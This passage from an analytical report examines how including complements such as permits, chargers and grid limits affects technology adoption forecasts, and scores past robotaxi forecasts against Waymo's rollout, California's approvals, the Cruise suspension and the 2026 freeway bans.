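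Before launch, borrowing parameters from older products has worked poorly. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2011), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, tried several ways of doing this for the Bass model, and all gave high percentage errors. Other methods also had trouble. *High-Definition Television* describes three published sales forecasts, available when the US government was deciding whether to support the technology, as differing widely. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* concludes that no single method is likely to be accurate, although it recommends building the forecast around a formal model. Forecasts without complements are much less accurate before launch than ten years later, so adding complements has more room to improve them, but the forecaster also has less evidence about how strongly complements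 affect adoption.

### Models that include a complement

Compact discs are one of the earliest cases that researchers modelled in detail. In 1987, Barry Bayus linked disc sales to the number of players. In *The Dynamics of Technological Adoption in Hardware/Software Systems*, Gandal and colleagues (1999) estimated that the availability of discs had a significant effect on player sales, and described the need for complementary products as a serious bottleneck. Louis Bucklin and Sanjit Sengupta modelled supermarket scanners and bar codes together in 1993, because a scanner saves little time until manufacturers print codes on their packages. Li and colleagues, and Zhou and Li, studied electric cars and charging stations in a similar way.

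This work is good evidence that complements affect adoption, but much weaker evidence that they improve forecasts. A record company in 1985 could not have known how many disc titles would be on sale in 1990, and that number depended partly on how many players people bought in the meantime. *The role of prices in models of innovation diffusion* uses the right standard for price, which applies equally to complements: a variable belongs in a forecasting model only if it improves predictions, however much it improves the fit to past data. A complement meets this standard most easily when it changes before the product being forecast. Households buy discs after they buy a player, so forecasters can use this year's player sales, which they already know, to help predict next year's disc sales.

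Wagenvoort's backtests of natural gas and hydropower offer a closer comparison. A curve with a fixed ceiling gave forecasts that were much too low over 30 years, because total energy demand kept growing. When he let the ceiling rise by 2% a year, the median forecast came close to the actual figures. Total demand is the size of the market and not a complement, but adding it as an outside variable with its own predicted path reduced the error. It helped because energy demand has grown by about 2% a year for a century, which makes it easier to forecast than the use of any one fuel. However, Wagenvoort expected the method to work well for these two technologies and took the 2% from the full historical record, so this was not a completely fair test.

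The arithmetic of errors shows why predictability matters so much. Suppose a plain curve has a typical error of 40%. A model with complements cuts this to 20% when the forecaster puts in the true values of the complements, for a skill of 50%. In reality, the forecaster has to predict them, and those predictions have a typical error of 35%. If the two errors are independent, and a given percentage error in the complements causes the same percentage error in the deployment forecast, they combine as

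√(0.20² + 0.35²) = 0.40

The complement-based model then forecasts no more accurately than the plain curve, although it describes the market much better. If the forecaster could predict the complements to within 15%, the combined error would be 25% and the skill 37.5%. If the error in predicting the complements stayed at 35% but deployment responded only half as strongly to them, the combined error would be about 27%.

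Backtests that use the actual values of the complements therefore measure the 20% and overstate the forecaster's skill. The calculation also suggests choosing complements partly by how well they can be predicted. Once a legislature has passed a law and set its starting date, the forecaster knows that date almost without error. Public trust ten years from now may matter just as much to deployment, but a forecaster who has to guess it could do better by leaving it out.

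### Solar power and the limits that came too early

Solar power is strong evidence against forecasts that include obstacles. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose energy projections are widely used, repeatedly forecast far less solar power than the world built. So did many energy-system models, which project the whole energy supply and often limit how fast solar can expand, how cheap it can become or how much of it a grid can absorb. Forecasts based on long-run cost trends did better for solar. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues documented the IEA's underestimates for both solar and wind, and argued for forecasting from these trends instead.

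*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes two common versions of this approach. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If a doubling cuts the cost of solar by 20% and production doubles every 2.2 years, as it recently has, the cost falls by about 10% a year and the two laws give the same forecast. Past data can't separate two variables that both change steadily, a difficulty that Bass and his colleagues also identified with price. The forecasts would differ if a government stopped subsidising production, because under Moore's law costs would keep falling anyway.

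Solar is a success for forecasting from capability, since this report counts unit cost as capability, but it is less clearly a success for plain curves. Wagenvoort also made a forecast using data up to 2010, when solar supplied 0.04% of the world's useful energy (the energy left after losses in delivery and use). By 2024 it supplied 2.4%. The amount of solar energy stayed within his 95% range, but always in the upper part, and only just inside it in 2024.

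He argues that official forecasts were so pessimistic partly because early estimates of the ceiling are biased downward. That is plausible for forecasters who fitted S-curves, but energy-system models mostly calculate the cheapest mix of technologies subject to constraints, so their errors more likely come from the assumed costs and limits.

Defenders of forecasts that include complements can reply that solar panels are unusual because they are modular. A household can buy ten panels and a power company ten million of the same design, and neither has to wait for the other. Existing grids could absorb solar power easily while it supplied a tiny share of electricity, and grid connection became a serious limit only once developers wanted to connect very large amounts. On this account, the modellers had found a real complement but applied its limit years too early. They also paid too little attention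 to complements that helped. Wagenvoort reports that a shortage of materials slowed solar between 2000 and 2010, and that government support in Germany and China then sped it up.

I find this reply only partly convincing. It explains the mistake, but German and Chinese policy would have been hard to predict in 2000, and a complement that nobody can predict doesn't improve a forecast. Modularity is more useful because it was visible from the beginning. A forecaster could have decided in advance to ignore grid limits for small, standard units until they supplied a few per cent of electricity, which would have avoided much of the error.

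It is too early to score the current solar forecasts. Wagenvoort and colleagues expect solar to supply about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year by 2050, roughly the total useful energy the world consumes today. The typical scenario in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has less than 8 PWh. But the 90% range of the Wagenvoort forecast runs from 18 to 290 PWh, because solar is still growing almost exponentially and the data give little indication of where growth will stop. If grid connections determine where it stops, a model of the grid could still improve the forecast.

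### Nuclear power and electric cars

The forecast for nuclear power erred in the other direction. Wagenvoort's plain curve, fitted to data up to 1974, gives a median forecast of about 11,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of useful nuclear energy in 2024, more than four times the actual figure of roughly 2,500. Growth slowed after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and the regulation that followed, which no curve fitted in 1974 could have predicted. A forecaster who expected much stricter safety rules could easily have made a more accurate forecast.

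That advantage did not last long. Growth had already slowed by 1984, and a curve fitted to data up to that year forecasts the next four decades reasonably well, although it uses no data on reactor safety and two of the three accidents had not yet happened. Wagenvoort chose nuclear power because it was a difficult case, so errors of this size are probably uncommon among technologies that succeed, though they may be more common among technologies that depend heavily on permission.

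Electric cars are still at a stage where accounting for complements might improve the forecast. The IEA has repeatedly raised its projections for them, as it did for solar. Wagenvoort's corrected S-curve has electric cars rising from about 20% of new car sales worldwide in 2024 to about 70% in 2030, above the 65% in the IEA's net-zero emissions scenario. He offers this as an illustration of the method, and it deserves no more confidence than an illustration because it uses only 15 annual observations, which are much noisier than the data on which the correction worked well. Norway's share rose from 22% in 2015 to 80% in 2021 with extensive government support. The curve has no variable for such support or for chargers, so a model that predicts a shortage of either should forecast a lower share for 2030. Sales in that year will show which forecast was closer.

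## Robotaxi forecasts and the rollout that followed

Forecasters gave firm dates for robotaxis, and most of those dates have passed. The forecasts' accuracy depends partly on what counts as driverless. The totals below include only public rides with no safety driver at the wheel or in the passenger seat. They include rides in cars that remote workers can advise, such as Waymo's.

### The rollout

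Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and soon expanded to other cities. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and California suspended Cruise's permits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that GM halted the service in 2023 and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

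| Year | Waymo's rides per week | Other US services without a safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Public service opens near Phoenix | None |
| 2022 | Low thousands at most | Cruise charges fares in San Francisco |
| 2023 | About 10,000 (May) | Cruise stops in October |
| 2024 | 50,000 (May) | None open to the public |
| 2025 | 250,000 (April), 450,000 (December) | Zoox offers free rides in two cities |
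| 2026 | 500,000 (March), over 500,000 (November) | Zoox, still with limited access |

The December 2025 figure is an estimate by Sacra, an investment data firm, but most of the others are Waymo's. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week and had provided 15 million in 2025, more than triple the year before. In late March it raised the weekly figure to 500,000 paid rides (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). It then published no higher figure for eight months. On 17 November a spokesperson said only that the service handled "over half a million" trips a week (FutureSearch, *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*).

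The true total was probably somewhat higher by then. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, puts it between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo's driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. California's September figures also suggest a higher total. The state had about 357,000 rides a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and some 55% of Waymo's cars. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000, but cars in newly opened cities probably carry fewer passengers.

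*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of about 4 million rides a month nationally, or more than 900,000 a week, but it seems to rest on a mistake. Herger scales up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of the fleet. But 1.4 million is close to the regulator's count for all of California, so Herger probably attributed rides by Waymo's 900 Los Angeles cars to the Bay Area.

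*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities by late October 2026 and listed 15 more as next. Waymo counts 270 million driverless miles in five of its metropolitan areas through the end of June. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) puts the pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total would have passed 300 million before October. Investors are still paying for much of this growth. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over incidents in construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

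No other American company operated on a similar scale. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs purpose-built cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that every Tesla robotaxi still had a human driver inside or in a car following it. Brooks is a harsh critic of Tesla, but even if he missed a few dozen unsupervised cars, they would barely change the US total.

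China is the only other large market. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports more than 250,000 commercial rides a week there, compared with more than 450,000 in the United States. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, had reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week for its own service in October 2025. McKinsey's figure may therefore leave out smaller operators such as Pony.ai and WeRide.

### What forecasters expected

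The boldest forecasts came from companies. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in ride-hailing service in 2021, and GM said in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, promised in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He mentioned regulation only to say he was confident of approval somewhere.

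Waymo also overestimated both how many cars it would have and how many trips each would make. In March 2018 it announced that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day, or 50 per car. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. It was providing 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. Waymo now plans to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

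Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and by his scoring none of those had come true even by January 2026. He chose the list to illustrate hype, so it doesn't show how accurate executives' forecasts are on average. Still, selection alone can't easily explain why all 18 failed.

The think tank RethinkX made the most radical of the forecasts that had an explicit model. Its 2017 report *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* predicted that on-demand self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which it assumed would come in about 2021. In the terms used earlier, the forecast treated approval as a gate, with very fast growth afterward because rides would cost far less than owning a car. In late November 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 6 million miles a week. At that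 rate, they would cover roughly 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

Academic researchers forecast slower adoption and mostly studied private cars. In *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Lavasani, Jin and Du used a Bass model with adoption speeds taken from earlier products such as mobile phones. They assumed that automated cars would go on sale in 2025 and that the market would take about 35 years to saturate. For the Netherlands, Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues (2018) instead built a system-dynamics model, which consists of linked feedback loops. The technology's maturity and price could change over time in the model, and the scenarios differed in how strongly government supported automation.

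Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute reached similarly slow projections by studying how long earlier car technologies, such as automatic transmissions, took to spread. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, which he has revised repeatedly since the 2010s, he expected most of the benefits only in the 2040s to 2060s. His comparison is sensible for private cars, which people keep for many years, but less useful for robotaxis, because a company can add thousands of cars to a fleet without waiting for people to replace their old ones.

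In the table below, a forecaster modelled a complement only if it had its own variable and predicted path.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016; GM, 2017 | Robotaxi service in 2021 and 2019 | Ford never launched; Cruise charged fares from 2022 and closed in 2024 | Mentioned at most |
| Lavasani and colleagues, 2016 | Automated cars on sale in 2025, saturation about 35 years later | Too early to score | Ignored |
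| RethinkX, 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles by about 2030 | About 0.01% of vehicle miles | Modelled: approval as a gate |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robotaxis in 50 large US cities before 2028 | 15 cities | Predicted separately |
| Waymo, 2018 | Capacity for a million trips a day in the early 2020s | Under 100,000 a day | Ignored |
| Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues, 2018 | Slow change in the Dutch car fleet over decades | Too early to score | Modelled: policy, by scenario |
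| Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; small supervised service from 2025 | Mentioned |
| Litman, editions since the 2010s | Most benefits in the 2040s to 2060s | Too early to score | Mentioned |
| Waymo, 2025 | A million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Over half a million in November | Ignored |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 35,000 US robotaxis in 2030 | About 4,500 Waymo cars | Insurance cost forecast separately, permits not |
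| McKinsey's experts | Robotaxis at large scale in 2030 | Not yet due | Mentioned |

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them in public every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together | 2024 | No plans anywhere by January 2024 |
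| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, in cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo reached ten markets in February 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
| A city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has seriously considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities by October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | San Francisco had something very close by 2024 |

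This format favours pessimists because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given. A forecaster who named 2100 for everything would have had an excellent score in 2020. Brooks's predictions were more useful because several of his dates were close enough to be proved wrong within a few years. He still gave only a lower limit on the date, not the date when he expected the service to arrive.

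On most readings, Brooks's prediction for 2032 was much too slow. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early. He declines to count it as a miss because remote workers help the cars and because the cars don't stop everywhere that a human driver would. Yet in mid-2026 he relaxed the definition for his prediction about 50 cities to include services with remote operators. Under the same rule, his remaining defence of the 2032 prediction would be that Waymo sometimes drops passengers a short walk from where they asked to go.

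Brooks doubted that Waymo could go from ten cities in 2026 to 50 in 2027, and he looks likely to be right. Waymo had already passed ten when he wrote, but adding the 15 cities it listed as next would bring it only to 30.

Brooks also tried to predict complements, but less successfully. He expected the first driverless taxis to use marked pick-up points, like bus stops, and thought a ban on human drivers in part of a city would be "the starting point for a turning of the tide". Waymo grew to half a million rides a week without either. Brooks correctly predicted that the special lanes would not come early but overestimated how much driverless taxis needed such changes to the street.

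### Forecasts that are not yet due

In December 2025, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. By Sacra's estimates, weekly rides rose from about 200,000 early in 2025 to 450,000 in December, and growth by the same factor in 2026 would bring them to 1.01 million. FutureSearch considers Waymo's target highly improbable. Its median forecast for the next weekly figure Alphabet reports, in early 2027, is 650,000.

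A simple logistic curve would have done better than the company's target. Three of Waymo's milestones are about eleven months apart: 50,000 in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. A logistic curve through them gives about 560,000 for mid-November 2026, near the bottom of FutureSearch's range of 550,000 to 700,000. Exponential growth at the most recent rate gives about 815,000 for the same date.

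But the same logistic curve levels off at 583,000, which would mean that Waymo had almost finished growing. The company's plan for five times as many cars makes that very unlikely. Early estimates of a ceiling tend to be too low, and they are sensitive to small changes in the data. If the true figure in March was 550,000 and Waymo rounded it down, the ceiling rises to about 680,000. A forecaster could reasonably have used this curve for the next eight months, but not for 2030.

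In 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast that the US robotaxi fleet would grow from about 1,500 cars to 35,000 in 2030 and take roughly 8% of the ride-hailing market. Growth at a constant annual rate would give about 2,800 cars after one year and 5,300 after two. Waymo alone had 4,488 in November 2026, roughly a year and a half after it had 1,500, so the vehicle forecast is on course or slightly too low.

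The revenue forecast looks harder to meet. Goldman Sachs expects $7 billion a year from those 35,000 cars, or $200,000 each. At 18 rides a day, passengers would have to pay about $31 a ride. Sacra's revenue estimate for February 2026 works out at about $17 a ride. The fleet could reach 35,000 on time and still earn less than forecast, unless each car becomes much busier or fares rise.

McKinsey surveys industry experts about every two years. In 2023 they expected robotaxis at large scale in 2029, and in the latest survey they expected them in 2030. The expected dates for most uses of self-driving technology slipped by one to two years, with driverless trucks moving from 2031 to 2032. The expected wait for robotaxis still fell, from about six years to five, because the date slipped by less than the time between the surveys. The experts ranked high costs as the biggest difficulty and regulation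 and liability in the middle, but the survey includes no separate forecast for any of these.

### Slow for the right reasons?

At the end of 2023, the sceptics' forecasts looked more accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, and Waymo kept operating. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. Even after that growth, Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis looks absurd, as does the forecast that a robotaxi service would not arrive until 2032, since San Franciscans were already using one.

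The sceptics' success up to 2023 is also weak evidence for modelling complements, because none of them needed to forecast permits, depots or public trust to expect a slow rollout. Brooks expected one largely because he doubted that the cars could manage without human help, which is a judgement about capability. Litman extrapolated from the slow spread of older car technologies, and Lavasani and colleagues took their growth rates from other products.

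RethinkX modeled a complement, regulatory approval, but still made one of the worst forecasts in the table. Its main mistake was assuming that rides would be far cheaper than owning a car. By Goldman Sachs's figures, depreciation and insurance alone cost a robotaxi operator about 85 cents a mile in 2025, before electricity, cleaning and one remote operator for every three cars. Owning a car cost at most a little over a dollar a mile. Arizona allowed a public driverless service before the date RethinkX assumed, and California followed, so a perfect forecast of the approval date would have left the prediction almost as wrong.

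## What delayed robotaxis: software, permission, cost or trust

RethinkX was wrong mostly about cost, but that doesn't explain why the cars came late. The four usual explanations each predict a different pattern of growth.

If software was the limit, rollout would have been slow even where the law allowed it, then sped up in many places at once as the cars became reliable. If permission was the limit, service would have started soon after regulators approved it. If cars or depots cost too much, companies would have left territory unserved even after regulators opened it. If passengers distrusted the cars, the cars would have sat idle where they were legal, or attracted riders only at low fares.

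Where a regulator approves a company only after it shows that its cars work, approval and readiness come at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether software or permission caused the delay. Places that gave permission without requiring a test are the most informative.

### Permission and service, place by place

Texas, Arizona and Florida all legalised cars with no human driver before any company could run a public service with them.

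| Place | When the law allowed driverless service | First driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | Late 2022 (Cruise), 2025 (Waymo) |
| Arizona | March 2018, by explicit order | October 2020 |
| Florida | July 2019 | 2026 |
| California | Paid rides from November 2020, by permit | 2022 |
| Wuhan, China | August 2022, by permit | August 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 | Waymo planned to open in London in 2026 |
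| New York and Massachusetts | Not by early 2026 | None by early 2026 |

Approval dates poorly predict the order in which American cities got driverless taxis. In the three permissive states, the time between legalization and the start of service ranged from two and a half years to more than six. California had stricter rules than any of them, but it got driverless taxis before Florida and now has more than half of Waymo's cars.

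Phoenix is stronger evidence than Miami against the theory that permission delayed robotaxis. Waymo may simply not have got round to Miami, but it began a public trial in Phoenix in 2017 and commercial service there in 2018. For most of the next two years, it kept employees at the wheel on most rides, although Arizona did not require them. In Austin, Tesla operated under the same Texas law as Waymo, but its robotaxis still had human supervision in mid-2026. The two companies also served the same public, so the difference most likely lies in their software or in how far each trusted it.

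The later speed-up also fits the software explanation. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, passengers in the state travelled less than half a million miles a month in driverless taxis until mid-2024, and nearly five million by September 2025. Waymo had had permission to charge fares in San Francisco since August 2023, but growth accelerated around the time it opened its service there to anyone with the app, which was the company's own decision. Service also grew in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta over the same period, under different laws.

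In New York and Boston, the law prevented Waymo from opening a driverless service, however good its software became. When Waymo began testing in New York City in 2025, state law still required a licensed person in the driver's seat. Massachusetts had not legalised driverless cars either, and Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would have required a human operator in each one. Waymo might not have opened a service in either city even if the law had allowed it, since both have snowy winters and Waymo had little experience of carrying passengers in snow.

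In China, city governments grant permission in stages, as a company moves from tests with a driver to tests without one and then to paid rides. Baidu started its paid driverless service in Wuhan as soon as it had the permit. This timing isn't strong evidence that permission caused the delay, because the same thing would happen if the city had been waiting for the software.

### Who is liable when nobody is driving

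Robotaxis did not appear first where liability law was clearest, as they should have if unclear liability had held them back. Britain has the most complete rules of any country in the table, and it had settled them before it had any public robotaxi service. Under an act of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim directly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator for cars with nobody in charge inside.

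American states did much less. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, while Florida treats the system itself as the operator. Under both rules, courts still decide who pays an injured pedestrian, using the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. California required companies to carry $5 million of insurance, but until July 2026 its police had no proper way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. By then, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the state.

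China also had no national rule on liability for driverless cars, but Baidu and its competitors expanded anyway. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation makes the car's owner or manager liable, with a right to recover from the manufacturer, but the national traffic law was still written for human drivers.

Robotaxi companies could manage without a special statute because there are few parties to sue. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo states that it owns all 3,871 cars affected by the recall. Because the same company develops the software and owns and operates the fleet, it can expect to pay for damage caused by software errors and can insure against it. A privately owned car that drives itself part of the time has an owner, a manufacturer and perhaps a separate software supplier, each with a reason to blame the others. Connected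 Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a summary of an industry white paper, lists liability among the reasons why few private cars will drive themselves in the next decade. The obstacles it lists for robotaxis are the costs of software, infrastructure and expansion.

### How long California's approvals took

California offers the best evidence on permission because two agencies published dates. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may use the roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers and reviews its plan for keeping them safe. A company needs the DMV's approval before it can get the commission's. The dates below come from the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

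| Area | Waymo applied to the commission | Commission approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 days |
| Part of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 days |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 days |
| Wider Bay Area and Los Angeles, Sacramento, San Diego | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 days |

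The longest wait for regulatory approval was eight months, whereas the boldest robotaxi forecasts missed by five years or more. In October 2018, Waymo received California's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel (Hawkins, 2018). The commission created a route to paid driverless rides two years later, but Waymo didn't apply for final approval to offer them until December 2022. Most of the time between its first driverless permit and its first driverless fare therefore passed before the commission had an application to decide.

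These waits somewhat understate the effect of regulation. Waymo first had to go through the commission's earlier programmes, for which it received approvals in July 2019, February 2022 and November 2022, according to its January 2026 application. A company may also delay applying if it expects a refusal. But Cruise was already charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, so the route was open to a company that regulators considered ready.

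The August 2026 approval is the clearest case of permission causing a delay. The DMV had approved the larger territory on 21 November 2025. Waymo took 68 days to file with the commission. Three months later, the commission asked for more information about children riding alone and passenger safety during disruptions such as power cuts. Waymo answered within two weeks, then waited three more months. In July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) said the late decision was slowing the company, which could not yet enter the new areas or charge for rides in its new Ojai minivan.

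The wait for approval probably delayed paid rides in San Diego by weeks or a few months, rather than by the nine months between the two agencies' decisions. CBS News reported that Waymo had planned to welcome its first riders there in mid-2026. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* reports that in July the company was still only about to start testing in San Diego without safety drivers, so it would not have been ready to open much earlier even with the permit. After the approval, Waymo said expansion would take time while it set up depots and chargers, as eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports.

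Permission was a bigger obstacle for Zoox than for Waymo. Zoox's San Francisco rides were free because the commission's pilot programme bars fares, as Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explains. The company also needed exemptions from federal safety standards written for cars with human drivers, because its cars lack steering wheels. A company with a different design might therefore have waited years for a permit that Waymo could get in 42 days.

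### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

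The dragging was a software fault, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to fix it. Cruise had also failed to disclose the dragging to officials. Its executives had played them a video of the crash, but a law firm hired by the company later found that connection problems had interrupted the video and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. If software had been the only problem, Cruise could have hoped to return soon after the repair, but it never again carried passengers without a safety driver.

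Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in Texas and Arizona two days after California's order, which had no force in those states, so losing California's permission can't explain the whole shutdown. The company said it needed to rebuild public trust. GM, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, ended the robotaxi business a year later, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. By then software, permission, trust and cost had all contributed, and we can't tell from the shutdown how much each mattered.

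The regulators' loss of trust after the crash was specific to Cruise. Waymo had the same two California regulators, and the public had just seen the same news. Yet the commission let Waymo expand into Los Angeles five months after the crash, and its ridership grew rapidly. If the crash had made regulators or passengers reject driverless cars in general, Waymo should have suffered too.

### Floods and freeways in 2026

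In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars after a software defect led some of them onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. Later that month, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, according to SFist (2026). Three of those cities are in Texas, which had legalised driverless cars nine years earlier. Waymo had permission, cars and customers there, but its software could not handle flooded roads.

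The freeway halt came a day later. The recall filing with NHTSA gives an unusually exact chronology:

- On 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in six separate events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.
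- On 8 June, the company decided on a recall. It began updating the software on 16 June and had finished by 29 June.

The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, but passengers could not ride on them until 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The public lost freeway rides for about ten weeks. The repair took the first six, and Waymo's own caution seems to explain the rest.

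The repair was not good enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV banned driverless freeway operations, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson on the "recurring incursions" that led to the ban.

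Waymo's behaviour outside California suggests that this second halt reflects a limit on capability rather than permission. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. To lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so the delay counts as one of capability until they can.

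The scope of a regulatory order also matters to a forecaster. In 2023, the DMV took away all of Cruise's driverless permits. In 2026, it barred Waymo from one type of road but let the service keep running on surface streets. In the diffusion equations, permission acted as a gate for Cruise but lowered the ceiling for Waymo. A forecaster who models every regulatory action as a complete stop would now overestimate disruption.

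### What the halt did to ridership

California's ride counts suggest but don't establish how much freeway access affected ridership. Hubbard puts them at about 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September, after freeway access had begun to return. If freeway access explained the whole rise from June to September, it would account for about 12% of September's rides.

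But the halt was already in full force in June and did not become stricter in July, so something else, perhaps summer holidays, must explain the further fall of 9%. Ridership was also weak in the summer of 2025 and recovered that September. Hubbard attributes that weakness to protests in Los Angeles, but two weak summers might instead reflect a seasonal pattern. The commission approved the larger territory in mid-August, so September's figure could also include the first riders in new areas.

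Trip lengths are also hard to interpret. The average ride rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, as we would expect if passengers could use freeways again. But the average was 4.0 miles in May, when freeways were open for most of the month, so a larger service area or more airport trips probably contributed.

Most passengers probably did not need the freeways. Waymo still provided more than 280,000 rides a week in California during the weakest part of the summer. After the November ban, it reported more than half a million rides a week nationally, all on surface streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

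### Why so many miles were empty

The figure that best supports the trust explanation is in the same third-quarter filing. Of the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California, 47.9% had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total miles rose 18% while rides fell 3%. By these figures, roughly 85% of the additional miles were empty.

Some empty driving is normal, since a taxi has to reach its next passenger. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed more than 86 million miles of Waymo's driving and about 14 million trips. Around 45% of the miles were empty, which is close to the share for ordinary taxis, according to Streetsblog (2026). The share fell from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025 as the service grew, according to The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. It rose again in the third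 quarter of 2026, undoing much of that improvement.

Either weak demand or preparation for expansion would produce this pattern. After the August approval, the area covered by Waymo's filing grew from five counties to 18 and from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Cars that drive around Sacramento before the service opens there add empty miles without adding rides.

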